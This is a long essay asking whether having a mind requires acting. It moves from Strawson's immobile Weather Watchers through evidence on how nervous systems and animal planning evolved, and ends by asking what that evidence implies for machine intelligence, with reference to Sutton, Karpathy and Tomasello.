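Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), argued against any essential connection between mind and behaviour. He imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet. They see the clouds, think about them and care a great deal about what the weather will be. A Watcher may hope for sun all morning and be disappointed when it rains. But they have no means of acting and cannot even try to act.

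Hilary Putnam had earlier described a milder case, the Super-Spartans. An article from the Royal Institute of Philosophy describes them as too proud to complain when they are in pain. They feel pain without showing it, but a behaviourist can reply that they are disposed to scream and that their pride stops them. This reply does not work for the Watchers, because they are not suppressing anything.

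Strawson's case threatens functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Functionalists define each type of mental state partly by its causal relations to bodily behaviour, according to Paul Churchland, who is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on behaviorism. If the Watchers are possible, a creature can hope for sun even though its hope has no causal relations to behaviour. A functionalist could accept this, because the Watcher's hope still has causes, such as a gap in the clouds, and effects on other mental states, such as later disappointment. That would preserve most of functionalism but mean giving up the content claim.

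A functionalist who wants to keep the content claim might say that the Watchers act after all. They direct their attention to one cloud and not another, and they try to work out when it will arrive. Strawson meant to exclude only overt, public behaviour, so he could accept some mental actions, though he later argued that there are few. Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, explains that Strawson counts only acts of will and "catalysis", which means preparing the mind to receive thoughts, as mental actions. We may decide to think about a problem, but we don't intentionally control which answer occurs to us. Even so, a Watcher that turns its mind to tomorrow's weather is doing something. A Watcher that never acted in any sense would have to let its thoughts come without directing them.

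Another reply is that the Watchers have dispositions to act that nothing ever triggers. On the usual action-based theory of desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, to want something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. A Watcher that wants sun would act if it believed some action would help, but it never believes this.

Strawson answered that the conditions that trigger a disposition must not include changes that turn a thing into an agent. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, illustrates the rule with his own disposition to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. A pile of the chemicals that make up his body lacks this disposition, even though it would applaud if someone organised it into a copy of him. Strawson says such a thing is at most disposed to acquire a disposition. Milligan reports that some commentators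 have dismissed this distinction as a quibble, and he cites Smith (1998), in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*.

Milligan thinks the distinction matters and wants a stricter rule. Gandhi would have tried to commit murder if he had come to believe that murder was desirable, but it would be absurd to conclude that he had a murderous disposition. Milligan therefore also excludes changes in what an agent believes is desirable, or in what it believes would bring about a desired outcome. The Gandhi case supports the first exclusion much better than the second. A thirsty man who doesn't know where the well is will walk to it as soon as someone tells him. On the action-based theory, his thirst consists in his readiness to use whatever he learns about water, so the second exclusion rules out the theory without refuting it.

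The disagreement is clearer if a Watcher comes to believe, falsely, that concentrating on clouds makes them part. If it then concentrates, it seems to have been disposed all along to try to bring out the sun. If it can concentrate and has no reason not to, but still doesn't, a functionalist will doubt that it wanted sun. Strawson can reply that it does want sun, because he defines desire by dispositions to pleasure and displeasure, and sun would please it while rain would not. He also suggests that some people with neurological injuries may have lost their dispositions to act but kept their dispositions to pleasure and displeasure. Such people would be better evidence than the Watchers, but they acquired their minds while they could still act.

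Grünbaum and Overgaard (2007), in *What do Weather Watchers See?*, raise a different doubt, arguing that perceiving objects in space presupposes an experience of one's own voluntary movements. A tree looks solid partly because we understand that walking round it would bring its other side into view. The Watchers have never moved, so they might have visual sensations without seeing clouds out in the sky. Other philosophers reply that even if every creature that sees can also move, seeing may not require the ability to move. A Watcher also sees clouds drift behind one another and reappear, which might be enough for it to grasp that they are at different distances.

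Supporters of Millikan can also reply that imagining a mind that never acts doesn't count against her theory, because it is a theory of what representation is in actual animals. Similarly, imagining water that is not H₂O doesn't count against the chemical account of water. But this reply works only if her theory is well supported as an account of all representation, and most of her evidence comes from creatures that act.

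Strawson himself ties having a mind to experience, where others tie it to action, so his view is not much help to someone who wants to attribute thoughts to a machine. He defines a mental being as one capable of experience, and he admits that he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". He considers a machine that sorts circles from squares, and another that answers personal questions kindly. If neither has any experience, then neither has any mental properties, and the second is not really kind. On this view, giving such a machine goals would not give it a mind.

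### Belief without desire

The Watchers have no behaviour, so they have no goals, but they do have desires. Strawson's case is therefore an example of a mind that never acts, but not of a mind without desires.

Some human desires also have no obvious connection with action. People can wish that they had never been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour whatever they do. In Milligan's example, a man hopes, for his friend's sake, that the friend is right about the composition of a strange substance on a distant planet. He has no interest in the substance itself and can do nothing about it. Defenders of the action-based theory may say that these are wishes and not real desires. Either way, the people in these examples act on many other desires, so the examples don't show that a creature could want things without ever acting.

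The most permissive theory of desire comes from Timothy Schroeder, who built on Dretske's work. On his view, a creature desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive learning from reward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this would allow a creature that can neither move nor feel to have desires, which will strike many people as outlandish.

To separate belief from desire, we have to change the Watchers again, so that they don't care about the weather or anything else. Such a Watcher sees dark clouds, expects rain, and infers that the ground will be wet. If the rain doesn't come, it revises its expectations. Is its expectation of rain a belief? Some people regard language models as real cases of this kind.

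A mind that never acts is hard to reconcile with success semantics, which defines a belief by what it does in combination with desires. Defenders of the theory could say that the Watcher's state would cause successful actions if we gave it desires and a body. But Strawson objected to stretching conditions in this way, so those who accept his rule cannot use this reply to show that the Watcher has beliefs.

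A broader theory of dispositions handles the case more easily. Owens (2014) argues that to be in a mental state is to have dispositions to act, think and feel in certain ways. The indifferent Watcher is not disposed to act, but it is disposed to draw conclusions from its expectation and to give it up when the evidence changes. Such dispositions are a large part of what we usually look for when we ask whether someone believes something.

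Belief might still bring a minimal goal with it. Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth, and if the Watcher aims at truth, it is pursuing something. But the phrase can also mean only that beliefs are correct if true and tend to change to fit the evidence. The weather program's estimates meet that description, even though the program doesn't seek the truth.

### Seeing accurately

Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), explains what perceptions represent without appealing to action or desire. When a friend walks away from you, her image on your retina shrinks, but you don't see her getting smaller. Your visual system separates the effects of distance from her actual size. Psychologists call this size constancy, and there are similar constancies for shape and colour. For Burge, these capacities distinguish perception from mere sensitivity to stimulation, because they let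 an animal represent how a thing is and not just how it affects the animal's senses. Your perception is accurate if your friend is the size you see her as being, whether or not you act on it.

Burge denies that accuracy can be explained as a kind of practical success. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, and an inaccurate perception can sometimes do that. A rabbit that sees every shadow as a hawk may outlive one that sees more accurately. An accurate perception can also be useless, as when you notice the exact shade of a stone you will never see again.

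His view suggests a different account of the frog. If its visual system tracks a thing's size at different distances, the frog may perceive a small moving body. It would then see the pellet accurately, since a pellet is a small moving body, and its mistake would be trying to eat it. Burge also thinks very simple organisms act without perceiving anything. A single-celled creature that swims away from a harmful chemical is active and has needs, but biologists can explain its movement without attributing perception to it.

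If Burge is right, the content claim is false of perception. Even the indifferent Watcher could see a cloud as coming nearer and be right or wrong about it. Expecting rain tomorrow goes beyond perception, so it would need a further account, perhaps one based on inference. Millikan's supporters can object that Burge takes accuracy for granted, when the problem was to explain how anything in nature could be accurate or inaccurate. Burge replies that vision science already explains how animals see by asking when their perceptions are accurate, and does not have to define accuracy in other terms first.

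## Did nervous systems evolve to control action?

Millikan's evidence comes from creatures that act, and so does nearly everything else biologists know about perception and memory, because almost every animal with a brain moves. One explanation is that nervous systems evolved to control behaviour, and that perception, memory and prediction developed because they improved that control. Biologists test this idea by comparing living species, studying fossils and genes, and modelling early animals that left no fossils.

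### From metabolism to the cortex

The neuroscientist Paul Cisek has worked out a detailed version of this explanation. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) criticises the usual division of the mind into perception, which takes in information; cognition, which processes it; and action, which carries out the result. Cisek traces this division to philosophers such as Plato and Descartes, who believed the mind was nonphysical and so needed perception and action to connect it to the world. Neuroscientists have not found these functions neatly separated in the brain. Signs of decision making, for example, appear in many regions.

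Cisek's alternative, phylogenetic refinement, starts with a simple ancestor and adds abilities in the order evolution added them. Evolution can only modify an animal that already works; unlike an engineer, it can't begin with a problem and design a device to solve it. Related species therefore share many features, and by comparing them biologists can work out roughly what their ancestors had and which changes came first. In a theory built this way, every mechanism must extend an older one.

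Cisek's history begins before there were nervous systems. A cell must use feedback to keep its internal chemistry within certain limits. It has to get some nutrients from outside, and if the water around it contains too little of them, it can move at random. Because nutrients are unevenly distributed, this will probably take it somewhere better. Cisek sees behaviour as the same kind of control as metabolism, except that the feedback loop runs through the outside world.

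Cisek dates the first neurons to 750 to 800 million years ago, in the outer cell layer of early animals. He suggests that when such an animal was hungry and food was present, its nervous system produced contractions that drew in water and food. If there was no food, a different pattern of contractions pushed the hungry animal elsewhere. Either way, the behaviour tended to remove the condition that had started it. Cisek calls this scenario hypothetical, but dopamine still affects the switch between feeding in one place and searching further afield in animals as different as nematodes, molluscs and vertebrates.

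The ancestors of vertebrates could also escape from shadows. When the light dimmed, a patch of light-sensitive cells at the front of the body triggered fast swimming that continued until the animal left the shadow. Later the patch split into two eyes, and the animal could turn away from a threat on one side. Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 520 million years ago, have one midbrain circuit for escape and another for approach. The two circuits have to respond differently when there are multiple stimuli. An animal can escape two predators by averaging the two escape directions, but if it averages the directions of two pieces of food, it will swim between them and miss both, so in the approach circuit one response has to suppress the other.

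According to Cisek, the mammalian cortex grew out of a region that guided foraging, and even object recognition began as a way of choosing actions. A hungry animal needs to know whether something is edible, and recognising it as an apple matters only if that helps the animal tell. He describes the history of nervous systems as the "continuous extension of such control further and further into the world".

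*Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* (Cisek, 2022) goes further and says that the brain's fundamental function is to keep the animal in desirable states, not to build knowledge about the world. But the history it gives includes prediction. The cerebellum seems to have begun with cells that cancelled out signals caused by the animal's own movements, and developed into a structure that could learn to predict those signals. *A short natural history of mental time travels* (Osvath and Johansson, 2024) describes a fish that swims toward a rock and can tell that it is moving and the rock is not. The fish has learned something true about the world because this helps it to swim.

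Cisek's evidence bears more on the origin of brains than on what they can do now. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, points out that a trait's original function may differ from its current one. Birds and bats both fly with what used to be front legs, and people might now use a brain region that evolved to guide foraging to do astronomy. Cisek does not explain human thought, and he allows that people may have developed a separate, step-by-step system for it. He considers this unlikely because evolution would have had to redesign, in a few million years, an architecture that had been developing for nearly a billion.

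He also uses "goal-directed" more loosely than the psychologists who tested rats with devalued food. He applies it to any behaviour that starts with an internal change, such as growing hunger. A hungry animal's random movements would count as goal-directed, although the animal expects nothing in particular from them.

### What did the first neurons do?

Biologists disagree about what early nervous systems controlled. Keijzer (2015), in *Moving and sensing without input and output*, distinguishes two views. On the input-output view, nervous systems evolved to connect sensors to effectors, such as muscles, so that an animal could respond better to its surroundings. The simplest nervous system would be a single neuron between a sensor and an effector. On the coordination view, nervous systems evolved to make many cells move together. The simplest nervous system would be a net of neurons spread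 through much of the body, like that of *Hydra*, a small freshwater polyp.

Keijzer thinks biologists have concentrated on how animals use what they sense to direct their movement, and have neglected how animals coordinate the parts of their bodies that move. In a rowing boat, someone has to see the rock ahead and call for a turn, but the call is useless unless the eight rowers already pull together. An animal that moves by contracting large sheets of tissue has to coordinate those contractions even if nothing around it changes.

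*Modeling spontaneous activity across an excitable epithelium* (de Wiljes, van Elburg and colleagues, 2015) used simulations to test whether a body could coordinate itself before it had neurons. The simulated animal was a tube with a skin one cell thick, and its cells signalled only to their immediate neighbours. A cell that received a random chemical signal fired a few milliseconds later and set off the cells around it. After firing, it ignored further signals for 20 milliseconds, so activity could travel outward but could not turn straight back. The researchers varied the size and proportions of the tube, as well as the rate of random signals, which ranged from ten a second in each cell to about one every seventeen minutes. To measure coordination, they counted neighbouring cells that fired within 2 milliseconds of each other and noted which way each pair was lined up. If most pairs were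 lined up the same way, a wave was crossing the body in one direction.

The simulated skin produced whole-body patterns without outside stimulus. In small bodies, this required only excitable cells that signalled to each other in both directions. Such patterns could in principle squeeze a worm-like body along, but the model left out contraction, so nothing in it moved, and nobody knows whether an animal with this kind of skin ever existed. The simulation makes the coordination view more plausible but doesn't show that nervous systems evolved that way.

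Living animals give it some further support. Bennett reports that sea anemones and jellyfish have neurons but mostly do not steer toward food. An anemone waits for prey to touch its tentacles, and a jellyfish may change speed when it detects food but doesn't generally turn toward it. Worms do steer, and they weigh one thing against another. The nematode *C. elegans* normally avoids copper but will cross a copper barrier if the smell of food on the other side is strong enough. Carbon dioxide attracts it when it is hungry and repels it when it is well fed. So neurons may have controlled movement before they controlled its direction. Steering itself is older than neurons, because single cells can swim toward food without them.

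Arendt (2021), in *Elementary nervous systems*, reviews 150 years of this debate and concludes that a nerve net probably came first and specialised local circuits later. *Is Empiricism Empirically False?* reports that Jékely and colleagues, who distinguished the two views, think both are needed and can fit into a single account. It remains uncertain when nervous systems first evolved. According to Keijzer, genetic evidence suggests that they existed tens of millions of years before any fossil evidence.

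Both views assume that early neurons were for movement, which some biologists doubt. In Cisek's account, one of the two earliest nervous systems controlled the body's general state by releasing hormones and later became the hypothalamus. Arendt describes proposals that the first neurons were secretory cells, which influenced other cells by releasing chemicals, or immune cells that monitored microbes. *Multiple Origins of Neurons From Secretory Cells* argues that secretory cells gave rise to neurons more than once. *Is Empiricism Empirically False?* summarises work by Moroz, who suggests that some of the genes involved first helped animals repair injuries. *Chemical multiplexing in the nervous system* reports that signalling by peptides, short chains of amino acids, is older than fast transmission between neurons.

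If these proposals are right, some early neurons helped animals grow, heal or fight infection, so nervous systems did not evolve only for movement. All the proposals fit the broader claim that nervous systems evolved to regulate the body and its interactions with its surroundings. None suggests that the first neurons evolved to gather knowledge for its own sake.

### The sea squirt's brain

The biology blog NeuroDojo (2010) corrects a popular story about the sea squirt that seems to support the narrower claim. In the story, the young animal swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself for life and then eats its brain because it no longer needs one.

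The larva does lose most of its neurons, but it never had many. In *Ciona intestinalis*, one of the best-studied species, *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis* (Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues, 2026) puts the larva's central nervous system at fewer than 100 neurons and 250 supporting cells. *Women in tunicate research* describes a count of about 335 cells, roughly a third of them neurons.

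The sea squirt then builds another brain. A few larval neurons survive, and some of the supporting cells become new neurons. NeuroDojo quotes a description of adults as having "perfectly good brains". *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks* describes the adult's cerebral ganglion and notes that the adult still responds to light. Changes in light can make it contract the siphons it pumps water through and release its eggs or sperm.

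Some sea squirts do lose their brains repeatedly. *Multiple Forms of Neural Cell Death in the Cyclical Brain Degeneration* describes a colonial species in which, at 18 degrees, all the adults die every week and their buds replace them. These adults have already settled and been feeding with working brains, so the end of swimming doesn't explain the loss.

The sea squirt is therefore poor evidence that only animals that travel need brains. It is also not evidence that an animal can have a brain without acting, since the adult still contracts its siphons and times its spawning.

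### Coping with a varied world

In *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed a more general account of why minds evolved. According to his environmental complexity thesis, the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. He uses "complexity" to mean variety. An environment is complex if it can be in many different states, and an animal needs cognition when those states call for different responses.

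Suppose a small sea animal can grow spines. In half of all seasons predators arrive, and an animal without spines then loses 10 offspring. Spines prevent this loss, but growing them uses food, so an animal that grows them has 4 fewer offspring whether or not predators arrive. The animal can smell the water at the start of the season and grow spines only if it detects predators. Its sense of smell is right 80 percent of the time.

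| Strategy | Loss with predators | Loss without predators | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never grow spines | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Always grow spines | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Grow spines after smelling predators | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3 |

In this case, smelling the water is worthwhile. But if the smell were accurate only 60 percent of the time, the average loss would rise to 4 offspring, which is no better than always growing spines. And if predators came every season, an animal that relied on smell would lose 5.2 offspring, instead of the 4 it would lose by always growing spines. So collecting information helps only if the world varies in a way that matters to the animal and the animal can detect the variation well enough.

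In the example, information helps only because it changes what the animal does. An animal that smelled predators perfectly but could not grow spines would gain nothing, so natural selection would not favour its sense of smell. This supports the idea that minds evolved to guide responses, but it doesn't show that they can do nothing else.

### When does looking ahead pay?

The animal in the example only has to detect the current state of the water. To plan, an animal also has to work out what would follow from actions it has not yet taken. This takes time and energy, so planning should evolve only where simpler methods fail.

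Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, used simulations to find where that might be. They start from the fact that vertebrates could see about a hundred times further when they moved onto land. A fish often sees a predator only when the predator is about to strike, while a land animal may see one long before that and have time to consider what to do.

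In the simulations, a prey animal had to cross a grid of 15 by 15 squares to reach safety. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. It chased the prey directly three-quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise. Some prey planned each move by simulating their own possible moves and the predator's replies, covering up to 5,000 future states. With four directions, there are 4,096 possible sequences of six moves and 16,384 of seven, so even the best planners could look only about six moves ahead, while safety was at least fourteen moves away.

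Other prey relied on habit. They picked a route that had previously brought a planner to safety and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did. Routes that worked became more likely to be picked again. Because the habits came from the planners' successes, both groups started with equally good knowledge.

To simulate open water, the researchers used an empty grid and let the prey see between one and five squares ahead. Survival improved as the prey saw further, but at every distance habit did about as well as planning, because the successful routes were nearly all alike and followed the edges of the grid. To simulate land, they added obstacles at ten densities, with 20 layouts each, and let the prey see as far as the obstacles allowed. Planning and habit did about equally well when the grid was nearly empty or very crowded. At intermediate densities, planners survived significantly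 more often than prey relying on habit. The planners used obstacles to hide and to lure the predator the wrong way.

Mugan and MacIver then compared their grids with real habitats, using a measure of how unevenly gaps are distributed. Planning had a significant advantage in grids that resembled land, but not in those that resembled coastal water or coral reefs. The advantage was greatest in a patchwork of open and closed areas, like a savanna. It also depended on distance vision. In the layouts that allowed the greatest variety of routes, planners that could see at most five squares did no better than agents that relied on habit and had unlimited sight.

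Planning also helped only in certain places. The researchers built a third kind of prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas and planned when it entered an area with many ways in and out. In the most complex layouts, it survived about as often as prey that planned all the time.

The comparison with habit probably exaggerates the benefit of planning. Real animals with habits respond to what they see, as when a rat sees a lever and presses it. The simulated habits were fixed routes, so the prey could not swerve even if the predator was right in front of it. Prey that ran behind the nearest obstacle might have done much better. But the weakness of the habits does not affect the researchers' comparison of planners with one another, in which simulating more future states improved survival most at intermediate levels of clutter.

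The prey also had a perfect map and an accurate model of how the predator would behave, which no real animal has. Mugan and MacIver also mention animals that don't fit a simple contrast between land and water. Groupers and moray eels hunt together, and cephalopods provide some of the best evidence of planning among invertebrates. Many reptiles live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence that they plan.

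Warm blood may explain the difference between reptiles and other land animals. Osvath and Johansson report that birds and mammals use about 20 times as much energy as reptiles and have at least 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size. Birds and mammals have to find far more food, and they can travel further to find it. Osvath and Johansson argue that such an animal benefits from simulating several possible trips before it sets out. On this view, good eyesight and patchy terrain make planning useful, but an animal also needs a brain that can plan and a way of life that makes such a brain worth having.

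### Anticipation without neurons

Organisms can prepare for future events without a nervous system. Arendt notes that selective perception, memory and a kind of decision making existed in single-celled organisms before nervous systems evolved. Several experiments have shown that single-celled organisms also anticipate events.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell that crawls in search of food. In 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed specimens to three spells of cold, dry air at equal intervals, and they slowed down each time. Many slowed down again when a fourth spell was due, although the air had not changed. The researchers explained this with a model in which the cell contains many chemical rhythms of different lengths. Regular cold spells bring the rhythms of matching length into step, and these keep going for a while after the spells stop.

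The bacterium *E. coli* anticipates changes in its surroundings without learning. When it enters a mammal, it first warms up and later, in the gut, runs short of oxygen. Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues found in 2008 that warming alone makes the bacterium turn down genes for using oxygen. They then grew bacteria in conditions where warming was followed by more oxygen, and the response weakened in fewer than 100 generations. In 2009 Amir Mitchell and colleagues found that lactose partly switches on *E. coli*'s genes for digesting maltose, a sugar it usually meets later in the gut, but maltose does not switch on the genes for lactose. The same team found that yeast exposed to the stresses of early fermentation becomes more resistant to those that come later.

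The bacterium and the yeast work like the plant that closes its flowers in humid air. If the order of events changes, an individual bacterium will keep preparing for the wrong event, and only its descendants can improve. A slime mould can adjust to a new interval within hours. But neither the bacterium nor the slime mould compares possible actions, so behaviour that suits the future does not by itself show that an organism plans.

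### Do apes and birds plan?

Researchers who study planning in animals therefore try to create situations in which neither an inherited response nor past reward could explain a good choice. In an experiment by Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call (2006), bonobos and orangutans learned to use a tool to get food out of an apparatus. Later they could see the apparatus but not reach it, and chose among suitable and unsuitable tools before going to another room. The researchers let them back in an hour later. The apes took a suitable tool away and brought it back more often than expected by chance, and some did so when the delay lasted a whole night.

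Caroline Raby and colleagues (2007) tested western scrub jays, birds that hide food and recover it later. The jays spent some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and others in a room where they got none. In the evenings they ate powdered pine nuts, which they could not hide. Then one evening the researchers gave them whole nuts and access to both rooms. The birds hid more nuts in the room where they had gone hungry. In a second experiment, the jays got peanuts for breakfast in one room and dog kibble in the other, and they tended to hide each food in the room that had lacked it.

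The jays had never been able to hide nuts in these rooms before, so past rewards for hiding nuts there can't explain where they put them. But they may have followed a simpler rule, such as hiding each kind of food where they had not found it before. In the wild, this rule would spread out their supplies, and a bird could follow it without imagining what it would eat the next day.

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath (2017) gave ravens tasks like those given to apes. The birds learned to open a box with a stone tool and to exchange a token for food. Later, before they could use the tool or token, they had to choose it from a tray of other objects. They usually chose correctly, even when they had to wait 17 hours to use it or when the tray also held a small piece of food they could eat at once.

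Johan Lind, in *What can associative learning do for planning?* (2018), argued that simple learning could produce the same choices. His simulated animals had no picture of the future. They stored two kinds of number and updated them after each experience:

v ← v + α(u + w′ − v)

w ← w + α(u + w′ − w)

- v is the strength of the tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain object or situation.
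- w is the learned value of the object or situation itself.
- u is the built-in value of whatever comes next, which is high for food.
- w′ is the learned value of whatever comes next.
- α is the speed of learning.

Suppose that food from the box is worth 10 and α is 0.2. The first time the tool leads to food, its learned value rises from 0 to 2. The second time it rises to 3.6, then to 4.88, and eventually it approaches 10. The tool becomes valuable in itself, much as money is to people, and the animal's tendency to pick it up grows too. After enough training, this tendency outweighs the attraction of a treat worth 3. The animal then takes the tool and ignores the treat, which looks like foresight and self-control. The delay before the box appears makes no difference, because the animal chooses based on the value it has already learned.

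Lind trained simulated animals much as the ravens and apes had been trained, and the simulated animals made similar choices. This does not prove that the real animals learned in the same way, but it does make the ravens' choices of tools and tokens weak evidence of planning, because the birds had already received food for using them. A better experiment would devalue the food after training, as Adams and Dickinson did with rats. If a raven learned separately that the food in the box had become disgusting, and then left the tool on the tray at its first opportunity, Lind's equations could not explain it, because they change the tool's value only when the animal experiences what the tool leads to.

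Brain recordings offer more direct evidence. In the 1930s the psychologist Edward Tolman noticed that rats often stop at a fork in a maze and look each way before choosing, and suggested they were mentally trying out the alternatives. Osvath and Johansson report that while a rat hesitates, cells in its hippocampus that normally fire when it is in particular places represent the different routes it could take. The recordings show that a rat's brain can represent places the rat has not yet reached, but they don't by themselves show that the rat compares those places to decide where to go.

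## Does the evolution of animal minds tell us what machines need?

If brains evolved to control action, it is tempting to infer that an artificial mind would have to control action too. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nervous systems evolved to control what animals do.
2. Perception, memory, prediction and planning evolved because they improved that control.
3. Therefore, intelligence is a means of controlling action.
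4. Therefore, a machine that controls no action cannot be intelligent.

The premises are historical claims, and most of the evidence supports them, although some early neurons may have helped animals grow or heal. The statement that intelligence is a means of controlling action is a claim about its function in the animals that have it now. The conclusion is a claim about necessity, because it rules out any intelligence that does not control action, whatever its origin.

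We can't infer what nervous systems do now from why they first evolved. *Is Empiricism Empirically False?* points out that biologists who trace nervous systems back to the control of movement or metabolism don't think the function of these systems has stayed the same. Even when we know what an organ is for, a machine may be able to do similar work without serving that purpose. The function of an eye is to guide an animal, but a camera forms sharp images without guiding anything. Arguing that a camera doesn't really see would require an account of what seeing is, which the history of eyes doesn't provide.

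### Starting with a squirrel

Sutton thinks AI researchers should focus more on what people share with other animals. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence", and he called language a "small veneer". A squirrel makes predictions, tries things and learns from the consequences all its life, without a teacher to give it the right answers. People learn the same way, and their ancestors did so before they could talk.

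Patel objected that no other animal has gone to the moon or made semiconductors. He also described the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's account of Arctic seal hunting. A hunter has to make the bait, find the seal and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone. In Henrich's account, nobody could work all this out alone, so each generation begins by imitating its elders. Sutton accepted the account but regarded imitation as a small addition to trial-and-error learning and prediction.

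Bennett (2021), in *Five Breakthroughs*, offers a history that fits Sutton's view. He explains the main changes in the brains of our ancestors as a series of new capabilities, each with many uses. Early animals with a left and a right side could steer toward good things and away from bad ones. Early vertebrates could learn which actions tended to bring reward in a given situation. The first mammals could simulate possible actions before taking them. A squirrel has these three capabilities but lacks the last two, understanding other minds and speaking.

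The time evolution took to produce an ability is a poor guide to how hard that ability is to build. On the dates above, about 300 million years passed between the first vertebrates and the first mammals, while speech took far less time to evolve once there were apes, which might suggest that the squirrel's abilities are the hard part. But in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI and Tesla, notes that bacteria existed for two billion years without giving rise to anything like an animal, and that delay may have had little to do with intelligence.

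In *The Evolution of Agency*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello also describes a series of stages, but he defines them by how animals control their own behaviour. He attributes goal-directed agency to early vertebrates, intentional agency to early mammals, rational agency to early apes and shared agency to early humans. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that the series starts too late, because many fish and invertebrates behave in sophisticated ways. That objection affects where Tomasello places the stages more than it affects his view that minds developed as forms of agency.

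Tomasello also says agency evolved because no organism can be ready in advance for every situation it might meet. An animal copes better if it pursues goals, decides how to reach them in its present circumstances, and checks whether what it is doing works. Engineers have a similar problem. Sutton told Patel that the world is too big for anyone to teach a machine everything beforehand, and that a new employee becomes useful by learning about a particular company and its clients. A machine doing that employee's job might need something like an animal's agency, because it too would meet situations it couldn't be prepared for.

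This is a good argument about machines that have to act in a changing world. Tomasello (2025), in *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, directs his advice to people who want AI to be more like humans. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* likewise recommends studying animals to build autonomous machines, because animals are the only successful autonomous agents we know of. They can keep up a course of action for a long time while balancing competing objectives. But a weather program doesn't have to balance objectives, and someone who wants better forecasts has no obvious reason to make it more like an animal.

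Some evidence suggests that the link between intelligence and action is not peculiar to our ancestry. Karpathy mentions ravens, which are very clever even though their brains are organised quite differently from ours. Octopuses are even more distant relatives, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a small worm-like animal. If flexible behaviour evolved separately in mammals, birds and octopuses, and all of them use their intelligence to guide action, the link is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

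### Selection works through behaviour

However, we would expect every evolved mind to serve action even if thinking could exist without it. Natural selection can favour a way of thinking only if it affects survival or reproduction, and thinking does this mainly by changing what an animal does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Tomasello's theory as holding that organisms make informed decisions in order to act, and that natural selection works on the actions.

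Suppose two birds live where a certain kind of dark sky brings rain nine times out of ten. Under such a sky, one bird puts the chance of rain at 90 percent and the other at 60 percent. Both shelter whenever rain seems more likely than not, so they stay equally dry, and the first bird's better estimate gives it no advantage here. If that estimate requires a larger brain, which needs more food, the first bird may even leave fewer offspring.

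Engineers can reward the better estimate directly. A common method is to score each forecast by log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened and a lower score is better. If rain follows 90 percent of dark skies, a program that always forecasts a 90 percent chance of rain will average about 0.47 bits, and one that always forecasts 60 percent will average about 0.80. Training can reduce this score whether or not anyone takes shelter. Developers train language models in much the same way, but score predictions of the next word instead of rain.

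This difference greatly weakens the argument from evolution. Evidence supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. If intelligence requires the control of action, all evolved minds will serve action, but selection will produce such minds almost every time even if intelligence has no such requirement. Suppose the probability that evolved minds serve action is 1 in the first case and 0.98 in the second. Someone who was 50 percent confident in the requirement should then become only about 50.5 percent confident.

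If we count mammals, birds and octopuses as three independent cases with the same probabilities, the figure rises only to about 51.5 percent. The 0.98 is only an illustration, but any number close to 1 gives a similar result. Separate origins support the claim about function, because they suggest that intelligence helps many kinds of animal act well, but they add very little support for the claim about necessity, since selection worked through behaviour in all three lineages.

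The objection shows only that we can't tell from animals alone whether a mind could be intelligent without controlling anything. Training a system to predict well doesn't guarantee that it will become generally intelligent.

### Does acting make intelligence learnable?

Defenders of the inference can reply that selection explains why minds serve action, but not how any of them became generally intelligent. Perhaps a system develops general abilities only if it has to cope with an environment that resists its actions. Karpathy gives part of the argument for this in *The space of minds* (2025). An animal has to handle many tasks and rivals trying to defeat it, and failing at one task may kill it. A language model can be excellent at some tasks and bad at others, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", because a failure doesn't end its existence. Sutton adds that a system has to learn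 about the physical world from the consequences of its actions.

Karpathy doubts that animals learn as much by trial and error as Sutton thinks. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so it can't have learned to run by practising. He thinks people use reinforcement learning mainly for motor skills, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and much less for solving problems. Patel replied that DNA holds far too little information to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution must provide mostly a way to learn rather than finished knowledge. Karpathy largely agreed. Sutton's defenders could also point out that the zebra can run so soon after birth because its ancestors ran from predators and survived, so action still explains the ability, even though the foal didn't learn it by acting.

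At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It started with almost no knowledge, pressed keys more or less at random, and succeeded too rarely to learn much. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which have already learned a great deal from text. In these newer agents, learning from recorded data came first and made successful action possible, which reverses the order in Bennett's history. This is Karpathy's recollection, not a controlled experiment, and computers and training methods also improved in the meantime. Still, it suggests that acting from the start can be a poor way to learn.

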